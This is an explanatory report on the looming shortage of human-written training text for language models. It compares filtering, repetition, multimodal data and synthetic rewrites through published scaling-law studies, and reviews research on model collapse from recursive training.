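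The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the size of the corpus. Mohri and colleagues predict that it would take about 10^30 FLOP for a corpus of 240 trillion tokens. If compute grows fourfold a year from 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, developers would reach that level in about 2030.

For now, moderate filtering is probably the best choice. Jha and colleagues found that unfiltered text used once beat strictly filtered text repeated 32 times, but they expected a moderate filter to beat both. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that looser filters helped when the best text was scarce, but quality mattered more when there was enough text to avoid heavy repetition. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that in German, where good text is much scarcer than in English, repeating a carefully filtered corpus well beyond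 four epochs still beat training on fresh, randomly chosen pages.

### Human data still unused

Video is probably the largest untapped source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens and its images to 300 trillion, compared with 510 trillion tokens of indexed text. These figures measure only the amount of data, and much of the video would do little to improve a language model.

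Speech and books are closer to existing training text, but there is much less of them. A billion hours of speech at 150 words a minute would provide about 11 trillion tokens. A hundred million scanned books the length of a novel would provide 12.5 trillion, about 4% of Epoch AI's estimated stock. Books might still be worth more than their size suggests, because they contain long, carefully edited arguments and many facts that are not on the web.

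Private messages and posts behind logins would add much more, if developers could overcome the privacy and legal objections.

### How many years these measures could buy

A measure that multiplies the useful supply of text by k postpones the shortage by ln k / ln g years if demand grows by a factor of g each year. Training datasets have grown about 2.4-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion, demand for text doubles each year instead.

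Epoch AI's estimate already counts the distinct text three times, so allowing for four epochs instead would raise the supply by only 24% and delay its exhaustion by about three months. The table shows what other measures would add in favourable conditions. The figure for unfiltered text is based on the assumptions that developers now use a fifth of the indexed web and could use the rest equally well.

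| Measure | Supply multiplied by | Years gained at 2.4-fold growth | Years gained at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding random tokens during training | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Kim and colleagues' best trained ensemble | 3.75 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Unfiltered web text | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Images and video | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Ensemble, unfiltered text, images and video together | 79 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

If human text would otherwise run out in 2028, the combined measures would extend the supply of training data to 2033 or 2034. This estimate is very optimistic, because it requires an ensemble of models that developers could not afford and assumes that a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text. If regularisation and looser filters each doubled the useful supply, and nothing else helped, developers would gain 1.6 to 2 years.

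Each of these gains can be made only once. After that, the supply would grow only as fast as people write new text. Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at about 3% a year.

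## Do rewrites keep helping as models grow?

In the bootstrapped pretraining experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters improved when it was trained on documents written by another model of the same size. Rewrites can make up for missing human text at the frontier only if much larger models improve too. A model trained on rewrites must also be able to surpass the model that wrote them, because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to write its training data.

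In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law that includes the share of rewritten text and the compute used to write it, then forecast the results of larger runs from that law.

### What rewriting costs

Roberts and colleagues count the compute for a run as

6ND + 4NᵣRD

N is the number of parameters in the student, D the total number of training tokens, R the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and Nᵣ the number of parameters in the generator. Training the student takes 6ND FLOP. Assuming a rewrite is as long as its source, the generator reads one source token for each token it writes. Reading and writing each take 2Nᵣ FLOP per token.

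If the generator is as large as the student and half the training tokens are rewrites, generation takes 4N × 0.5 × D, or 2ND, which adds a third to the training compute. Rewriting everything would add two-thirds. With a generator a tenth of the student's size, rewriting half the tokens would add only about 3%. The rule excludes the compute needed to train the generator and any savings from reusing the rewrites across runs.

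### The terms of the law

The law extends the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The terms with A and B are the usual penalties for limited model size and limited training text. E(R) replaces Chinchilla's constant floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. It depends on how well the training mixture matches the test text. Human text may cover some of the test material better, while rewrites cover the rest better. The formula is

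E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

where λₙ is the weight of the material that human text covers better, and λₛ the weight of the material that rewrites cover better. ρₙ measures how well rewrites cover the human text's part compared with human text itself, and ρₛ measures the reverse. As R rises, the λₙ term increases because rewrites displace human text, and the λₛ term decreases because they fill gaps. The floor is lowest where the two effects balance.

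F is a penalty for repeating human text, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues:

F = P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

T is the number of distinct human tokens, so (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over them. The penalty is zero if the developer has enough text to avoid repetition. P and s are fitted constants.

Roberts and colleagues measure loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of the test text. Their main test, Paloma, averages 16 sources, including Wikipedia, social media and computer code. Their fitted constants for this test give the following floor.

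| Share of rewrites | Floor, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.806 |
| 10% | 0.730 |
| 33% | 0.723 |
| 100% | 0.790 |

By this formula, the first 10% of rewrites yields about 90% of the possible gain. A small amount of rewritten text supplies most of what the human corpus lacked. Adding more helps only a little and eventually does harm.

Under the law, rewrites lower the floor by the same amount at every scale. The data support this assumption across the 3,333-fold range of compute tested. Roberts and colleagues took the best run at each combination of budget and rewrite share, and subtracted the loss of the best run on human text alone. The differences fell on a single curve, with a typical error of 0.004 bits per byte against a maximum gain of about 0.08.

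### With plenty of human text

In one set of experiments, human text was abundant and compute was limited. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small model trained on 11 trillion tokens, rewrote each page as a mathematical exposition, a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a tutorial.

The share of rewrites that gave the best results on Paloma rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. The benefit of rewrites stayed constant, so the best share rose because generating them took less compute relative to training. At the smaller budget, the best student has about 0.3 billion parameters, and having a 1.7-billion-parameter generator rewrite a third of its text would more than double the total compute. At the larger budget, the student has 22 billion parameters, and rewriting the same share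 adds less than 2%.

The law was fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and predicted the loss of the 32% run at 10^22 FLOP to within 1.1%. Roberts and colleagues trained four models at that larger scale, each with 22 billion parameters, on 76 billion tokens. The table compares these models with the generator. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Model | Paloma | Mathematics | Code | Question-answering accuracy |
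|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% rewrites | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| Generator | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

Rewrites greatly improved the prediction of mathematics and code but hardly changed accuracy on general questions. Programming languages and RedPajama, a mixture that includes code, account for 47% of the Paloma gain, and five social media sources account for another 43%. Eight sources of ordinary web pages, news, encyclopedia articles and research papers together account for only 4%. When Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to each source separately, the best share of rewrites for Wikipedia and two web collections was zero throughout the range they tested.

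Rewrites helped most with code and casual conversation, which are scarce in the human-written corpus, FineWeb-Edu. Some of the improvement was probably distillation, because SmolLM2, which generated the rewrites, had trained on specialised code and mathematics collections that the student never saw. A frontier developer already has such material, so it would gain less from a generator trained on it.

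### Comparing the student with its generator

The model trained with 32% rewrites predicted text better than its generator on 10 of the 16 Paloma sources, using about a tenth of the generator's training compute. This shows that a generator's performance does not strictly limit its student's, but the comparison overstates how much the rewrites helped. The model trained only on human text also beat the generator on six of those ten sources. On the other four, the student with rewrites beat the generator by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

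The comparison also used the post-trained version of SmolLM2, and post-training usually makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The student beat the SmolLM2 base model on only three sources, two collections of Wikipedia articles and one of news. It was well behind both versions in mathematics and code. The student also had 22 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the generator, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the rewrites.

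### With five billion tokens of human text

A second set of experiments is closer to the problem frontier developers face. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and trained students with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each student's generator was a model of the same size that had been trained for one pass on the same 5 billion tokens. To teach the generators to follow rewriting instructions, the researchers used 4,000 examples (7 million tokens) from GLM-5.2, a much stronger model.

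These generators were weak. Even the 3-billion-parameter generator's rewrites beat SmolLM2's in only about 39% of comparisons by two AI judges. Mixtures that included its rewrites still outperformed the best run on human text alone, and the same was true at every smaller size.

The advantage of rewrites grew with compute. For the largest student, the best tested share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the human text to 71% with enough for 24. The 71% mixture contained about 81 billion tokens, made up of nearly five passes over the human text and about 58 billion tokens of rewrites, or about 12 versions of each document. The student trained on it reached a loss of about 1.16 bits per byte. A student that used the same compute to repeat human text finished at 1.51, though its best earlier checkpoint reached 1.24.

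The baseline might have done better with different settings. Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on a small model with fresh text, and the much stronger regularisation that Kim and colleagues used would probably have narrowed the gap. The compute totals also leave out the generator's pretraining, which takes as much compute as one pass by the student. Counting it would add a third to the smallest budget but only about 4% to the largest.

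Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget. On general questions, the 3-billion-parameter student did better without rewrites until the budget exceeded six passes, and the 550-million-parameter student did so at nearly every budget.

The examples from GLM-5.2 were too few to transfer much knowledge, but the generator's post-training did affect its student's loss. When Roberts and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter generator a fuller post-training procedure, borrowed from SmolLM2, its student's loss fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte on average. Programming languages and RedPajama accounted for 80% of the reduction, and loss rose on half of the 16 sources. Outside information in the post-training data may explain part of the improvement.

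### Why 30% is not a general rule

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues also found that around 30% rewritten text worked best, although they didn't count the compute used to generate the rewrites. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of synthetic text and unfiltered web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages either in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers.

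With a large data budget, training on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training entirely on rewrites was no faster than training on web text, and the researchers projected that it would be worse for larger models. Raising the share of rewrites from one-third to two-thirds helped slightly with more training data but hurt slightly with larger models.

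Kang and colleagues also tested textbook chapters that the generator wrote about topics sampled from the web. Models trained only on these chapters did much worse than models trained on web text. Models trained on mixtures with one-third textbooks overtook the web-text models after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained on two-thirds textbooks never did. The advantage of the one-third mixture appeared to fade as models grew. Unlike the rewrites, the textbooks had no source pages to keep them varied.

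Tramel (2026), a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, also objects to synthetic textbooks on practical grounds in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, because nobody can list everything a model should know. Microsoft's Phi models used about 7 billion tokens of synthetic text in 2023 and about 400 billion in 2024. Tramel estimates that frontier models need around 10 trillion tokens in total, and notes that rewriting the web has already produced synthetic datasets of more than a trillion tokens.

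The agreement on 30% is partly a coincidence, because the best share of rewritten text depends on the human text. Unfiltered web pages are full of errors and clutter, which rewriting can remove. FineWeb-Edu is cleaner but narrow. When Roberts and colleagues replaced it with DCLM, a stronger web corpus, the estimated best share fell to about 8%, even without counting the compute used for rewriting. Rewriting lowered the floor by only 0.006 bits per byte, about a fourteenth as much as with FineWeb-Edu. These tests used models with fewer than 700 million parameters, but they suggest that developers with excellent human text have less to gain from this kind of rewriting.

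### How good the generator has to be

The evidence so far suggests that a modest generator can write useful text, which would avoid the expense of using a very capable one at the frontier. Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 generators with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters by training 1-billion-parameter students on their rewrites. The 8-billion generator was better than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one and was worse at encyclopedia-style rewriting.

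*BeyondWeb* (2025), a study from the data company DatologyAI, found a lower threshold. As Tramel summarises it, a 3-billion-parameter generator did about as well as an 8-billion-parameter one. With either, an 8-billion-parameter student needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy it reached on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. Tramel calculates that the total compute, including the smaller generator's, was 14% of the original, not counting the compute for reading the source documents. RedPajama is a fairly weak baseline, so the saving over a carefully filtered corpus would be smaller.

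*BeyondWeb* also found that students trained on a single style of rewrite stopped improving, while those trained on several styles kept improving well past the usual amount of training. This limits what developers can gain by running one prompt over the same pages repeatedly, even though it would be cheap. Tramel estimates that a 3-billion-parameter generator on 2026 hardware can write a billion tokens for between $0.75 and $3.70.

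By the same estimate, using an 8-billion-parameter generator to rewrite a third of the text for a frontier-scale student with 2.9 trillion parameters would add about 0.06% to the training compute. A generator as large as the student would add 22%. Nobody has published a test of whether rewrites still help when the student is hundreds of times larger than the generator.

Small generators can do better with training. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter generator, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the student at its current stage. They measured usefulness by whether a document became easier for the student to predict after the student had trained on a separate set of reference tasks. Whenever the student stopped improving, they updated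 the generator and produced new text.

Each student received a tenth of the human text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, taken from DCLM. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests. The students given fresh text trained on as many tokens as those given rewrites, but none of their text was synthetic.

| Student | Human text available | Repetition | With rewrites | Fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
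| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion parameters | 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

The gain over repetition did not shrink as the students grew, and the two larger ones did slightly better with rewrites than with fresh text. The smallest student closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text when the generator had been trained with reinforcement learning, but only 39% when it hadn't. One reason is that the generator often made things up before that training. When it turned documents into questions and answers or similar forms, only 35% of the results were faithful to the source, compared with 96% after training.

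These results do not mean that rewrites are better than new human text in general. The reference tasks came from FLAN, a collection of questions and instructions, so the reward favoured text that resembled the tests. At 2 billion parameters, the student trained with rewrites did better on questions about science and common sense but worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The generator had also trained on far more text than its students, although the faithfulness reward discouraged it from adding outside facts.

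### Predictions that the gains will end

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are much more pessimistic about large models. They count each repeated or rewritten token as a fraction η of a fresh one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is the amount of fresh human text and D′ the amount of repeated or rewritten text. As D′ grows, η falls, and the total contribution ηD′ approaches a ceiling. In fits to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, this ceiling drops as models grow and as the amount of human text per parameter increases. The table uses the constants from these fits. A value of 1 means the extra text can at most be worth as much as the original human text.

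| Student | Human tokens per parameter | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 20 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 600 million parameters | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| 7 billion parameters | 20 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 billion parameters | 2 | 1.3 | 0.03 |

Qin and colleagues predict from such figures that rewriting becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above when human text is plentiful. By the same formula, with only a tenth of the recommended amount of text, rewriting can still double the supply for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the benefit almost disappears at 100 billion. Every row beyond 600 million parameters is an extrapolation.

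Roberts and colleagues cite their own 22-billion-parameter student, which did better with rewrites than without, as evidence against this prediction. But the two teams measured different things. Qin and colleagues tested their models on unseen documents from Dolma 3, the same corpus that supplied the training text. Rewrites can't match those documents better than more text from the corpus would. Under Roberts and colleagues' formula for the floor, the best share of rewrites in such a test is zero if human text is unlimited. Their results for Wikipedia and ordinary web pages are consistent with this.

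The laws also differ in how rewrites can help. In Qin and colleagues' law, η cannot exceed 1, so replacing a fresh token with a rewritten one never helps, and rewrites can only add quantity. In Roberts and colleagues' law, rewrites can also supply styles and subjects that the corpus lacks, and that benefit remains however much human text there is. Both effects are probably real. If so, rewriting will do little to help large models predict more text of the same kind, but it can still improve abilities that they learn poorly from the corpus.

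The generators may also explain some of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues used off-the-shelf SmolLM2 to paraphrase each document up to 16 times. Yu and Xiong's faithfulness results show that a small generator not trained for rewriting can introduce many errors. These errors may hurt larger students more, because larger students learn more from the original text. Nobody has tested whether a generator trained for rewriting would raise the ceiling that Qin and colleagues measured.

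Another predicted limit comes from a separate group. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, generated mathematics problems and solutions from web documents, then used them to continue training Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the error rate on MATH, a collection of competition problems, to a curve:

error = B/(Dₗ + D^b) + E

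D is the number of synthetic tokens, Dₗ represents what the model had already learned in pretraining, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited synthetic text. The curve correctly predicted the results for the largest dataset tested, 4.5 billion tokens, where the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3% of the problems. Extended further, it predicted that the gains would begin to level off after about 300 billion tokens, at 81.6%.

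That plateau is at 67 times the size of their largest dataset. The curves also predict that with a trillion tokens the 3-billion-parameter model would overtake the 8-billion one, by 83.1% to 82.6%. This is implausible and suggests that the curves are unreliable so far beyond the data. Even if the forecast were accurate, it would cover only one method of generating problems and one test with a maximum score, so it would not show that pretraining on rewrites stops helping at 300 billion tokens.

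### The distance to frontier scale

All these experiments are small compared with the training of frontier models. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used nearly 10^27 FLOP in total, about 100,000 times as much as the largest run in the table.

| Study | Largest student | Compute of the largest run, in FLOP | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful text | 22 billion parameters | 10^22 | FineWeb-Edu |
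| Roberts and colleagues, scarce text | 3 billion parameters | 2 × 10^21 | 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | 10^21 | Unfiltered web pages |
| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion parameters | 8 × 10^20 | Up to 4 billion tokens of DCLM |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 600 million parameters | Under 10^21 | Dolma 3 |
| Qin and colleagues, 2025 | 8 billion parameters | 2 × 10^20, after pretraining | Mathematical web pages |

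The largest run also used only about 3.5 tokens per parameter (76 billion tokens for 22 billion parameters), while developers commonly use 20 or more. Rewrites might help less if a model had already seen much more human text. Roberts and colleagues tested only four styles of rewriting and did not measure how often the rewrites contained errors.

If the best share of rewrites is about a third, rewriting alone would do little to relieve the shortage. When 32% of the training tokens are rewrites and developers use the human text only once, the corpus is 1.5 times as large as the human text. With demand growing between twofold and 2.4-fold a year, that would postpone the shortage by five to seven months. Larger shares become worthwhile when text is scarce, as in the 5-billion-token experiments, but each extra rewritten token is then worth less than a token of new human text.

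Yu and Xiong's results allow a more optimistic estimate. For their 2-billion-parameter student, training on rewrites was equivalent to having 3.4 times as much fresh text as repetition was equivalent to. If a frontier developer could achieve the same multiple, it would gain 1.4 to 1.8 years. Further rounds of rewriting would not keep adding years, because their students stopped benefiting from new rewrites after about three rounds.

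## Do models get worse when they learn from models?

Text written by models may damage the models that train on it, and the damage may build up as each model writes training text for the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) called this process model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare content, and in late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

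### How copying loses rare content

Shumailov and colleagues identify three kinds of error that can build up over the generations. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because a generator produces a finite amount of text and so leaves some things out by chance. The second occurs when a model can't represent its data accurately, as when someone fits a single bell curve to measurements that form two separate peaks. The third occurs when the training procedure misses the best available model, which can happen even with unlimited data.

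Sampling error alone can cause collapse, and it removes rare content first. Suppose a model has learned a corpus perfectly and writes a new one of the same size. A fact stated once in the original has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the copy. The chance is 5% for a fact stated three times and 0.005% for one stated ten times. Later generations of models cannot recover a fact that has disappeared. A bigger corpus doesn't help unless it states the fact more often.

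The same process narrows a bell curve. Someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a curve, draws 100 artificial heights from it, fits a new curve to those, and so on. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The variance comes out slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With n samples per generation and an original variance V, the expected variance after k generations is

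V × (1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 samples per generation, the average variance shrinks by 1% each generation and is about 37% of the original after 100 generations. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13% of its original variance.

Statisticians can correct the variance estimate so that its expected value stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero in practically every run. A typical corrected run loses nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 generations, and its mean drifts by about one standard deviation of the original distribution.

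The speed of collapse depends on the sample size. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37%. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation for data with a fixed set of possible values, and conclude that at web scale humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare facts would disappear much sooner, since more than a third of facts mentioned only once are lost in the first copy.

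### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block. These continuations became the next generation's training set, which was as large as the original.

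In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on no human text. They still learned part of the task, but with a loss of performance that the paper reports as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Schaeffer and colleagues, working from an earlier version of the paper, put the final perplexity 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In the other version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

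Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition was not the underlying cause, because penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues worked very differently from frontier developers. They used a tiny model, did not filter its output and, in the version that degraded most, discarded all the human text. They also generated text by beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations and so removes unusual text even before the next model starts training.

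### Replacing human text or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens when developers keep the human data and add each generation's output to it. Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of d features. Each generation contributes T examples, with random noise of variance σ². If synthetic data replaces the old data, the error after n generations is

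σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulates, the data from generation n makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise adds 1/n² to the squared error. The final factor is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² instead of n, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the process runs.

The table gives the error relative to a model trained only on the original data. The middle column shows the case where the latest model generates an entirely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one.

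| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic dataset | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. The table shows the models' loss on stories kept out of training.

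| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

How the generator selected tokens made a large difference. After ten generations of replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss was 2.91 with ordinary sampling but 9.85 with sampling that strongly favoured likely tokens. This suggests that beam search worsened the decline in the OPT experiment.

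These results are evidence against the prediction that models will become useless, but they are weaker evidence that synthetic data can help a developer who is short of text. In the regression, accumulated synthetic data never makes the model better than one trained on the original data alone. The language models did improve, but by the fourth generation they were training on four times as many tokens, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not compare them with models that used the same compute to repeat the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so even the original data was not human text.

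Even with accumulation, error rose slowly in a test with generated faces. The models also stopped producing details such as glasses, although they could still reconstruct them in existing photographs.

Later theory supports the main result, with conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that models fitted by maximum likelihood can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that standard statistical assumptions hold. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly. Developers could also prevent collapse by producing more data in each generation. In one example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), where every generation adds a small systematic error, the synthetic dataset has to grow faster than the square of the generation number.

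### Can a small synthetic share stop scaling?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reply that mixing in human data does not solve the problem. They also study linear regression, but they train a single model on a mixture with a fixed share p of synthetic examples. For a large dataset of n examples, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling unless the synthetic share approaches zero.

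This is the basis for the paper's warning that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. But at 1%, the floor is only a ten-thousandth of c². If c² equals the noise variance σ², the floor is as large as the first term only once there are 10,000 examples per feature. At a 32% share, the floor is about a tenth of c², so about ten examples per feature are enough.

The result assumes that the human data matches the test exactly, that the synthetic data keeps the same error however large the dataset grows, and that nobody filters the synthetic data. Roberts and colleagues' human text did not meet the first assumption because it covered parts of the test poorly, which helps explain why they could lower their loss floor with rewrites. Dohmatob and colleagues also let the human data grow along with the synthetic data, which a developer who has run out of human text cannot do.

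The formula can be adapted to that case. If the human examples alone give an error e, doubling the dataset with synthetic examples changes the error to about e/2 + c²/4, which is lower than e if c² is less than 2e. A generator as accurate as the human-only model, with c² equal to e, would cut the error by a quarter. But this calculation assumes that the generator's mistakes are unrelated to the random noise in the human sample. If the generator learned from that same sample, it repeats the noise, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula gives an error of 1.25e. In this simple setting, an equally accurate generator helps or hurts depending on whether it learned from other data.

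Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Even moderate shares of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected the loss to level off eventually, but the experiment did not show that. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones at first, but worse beyond about 30 billion tokens. The largest model had only 204 million parameters, and unlike the rewrites a developer would use, the synthetic stories were not filtered or based on source documents.

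### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four concern the model's output, which may lose variety, lose or blend whole categories, lose rare content, or include things with no basis in the original data. The last defines collapse as a change in the scaling law.

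Researchers can read the same graph in opposite ways. In one study of an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because error had stopped rising. The OPT experiment is also ambiguous. Perplexity levelled off, so Schaeffer and colleagues think the experiment shows collapse only if collapse means that a model invents content.

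Schaeffer and coauthors argue that forecasts should reflect what developers do in practice: keep old data, improve their filters and train on more text each time. Under those conditions, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They expect models to lose some rare content but cannot say how much, and they leave open whether scaling laws will change. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so this is not an independent assessment of it. It is still useful to distinguish average error from the loss of rare content, because a model can keep a good average score while forgetting things that few people ask about.

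### What a filter can prevent

Developers rarely train on a generator's unfiltered output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) measured how much good material a filter could find. The researchers trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that summarise what a matrix does, and counted answers within 1% of the true values as correct. The model's first answer was correct 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates and selected the one to which it assigned the highest probability, accuracy was 19.2%. At least one of the 50 was correct in 60.4% of cases, so the model often produced a correct answer but failed to select it.

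An imperfect filter can be enough. Feng and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier that learns yes-or-no answers from unlimited data. If the filter keeps a share φ of the correct answers and ψ of the wrong ones, training succeeds as long as the generator's error rate is below

φ/(φ + ψ)

A classifier trained on model-generated answers learns the opposite of the truth when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its training set. Without a filter, this happens once more than 50% of the generated answers are wrong. A filter that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises that limit to 75%.

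A more capable model can be a worse filter. When Feng and colleagues trained models on news summaries written by Llama 2, they got better results when Llama 2 selected the summaries than when the newer Llama 3 did.

Filtering also has a long-term drawback. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that accepts only data consistent with its own slightly wrong estimate of the truth. At first, filtering removes noise and the model improves. Over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, including its errors, so the early gains can level off or reverse. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model converges but not the estimate it converges on.

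Yi and colleagues saw the early benefit of filtering in an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered output, it produced digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. Here too, outside information entered the loop through the filter, and it made up for much of the missing data. A filter can also introduce bias, which is almost absent in a proof checker but common in a language model that judges style or relevance.

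### How much human data is enough?

In May 2026, several outlets reported that a single piece of human data could prevent collapse. The claim comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), later published in *Physical Review Letters*. They studied exponential families, a group of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. In each round, they fit the model to M data points it had generated, plus any points from outside. Fitting by maximum likelihood leads to collapse when there is no outside data, but adding even one outside point every round can keep the model within a stable range, however large M is.

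Avoiding collapse in this sense is a low bar. Jangjoo and colleagues show that the long-run probability of finding the model with parameters θ is proportional to

e^(−2mD)

where D measures how far the model with those parameters is from the outside source. For a bell curve of known width, this means that the model's mean is about as accurate as an average of 2m human observations. With one outside point per round, it is as accurate as an average of two, even if the model generates a million points each time and first learned from a thousand real ones. The loop has forgotten nearly all its original data without collapsing. To become more accurate, it would need more outside data in every round.

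The researchers warn that large neural networks behave very differently from these models. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) mentions evidence of a similar effect in one simple type of neural network and says the group hopes to test larger ones. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues from existing evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough, and tries to calculate how much is needed. The two papers may not conflict, since one requires only that the model remain stable and the other may require more. Neither suggests that a developer could keep scaling with only a small amount of human text.

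### Unmarked machine text on the web

A developer who commissions synthetic data knows which documents are synthetic, which model wrote them and what sources it used. They can check the documents, limit their share of the training data or delete them. Machine-written text in a web crawl comes without this information. People may have selected the better outputs before publishing them, but spammers publish whatever attracts clicks.

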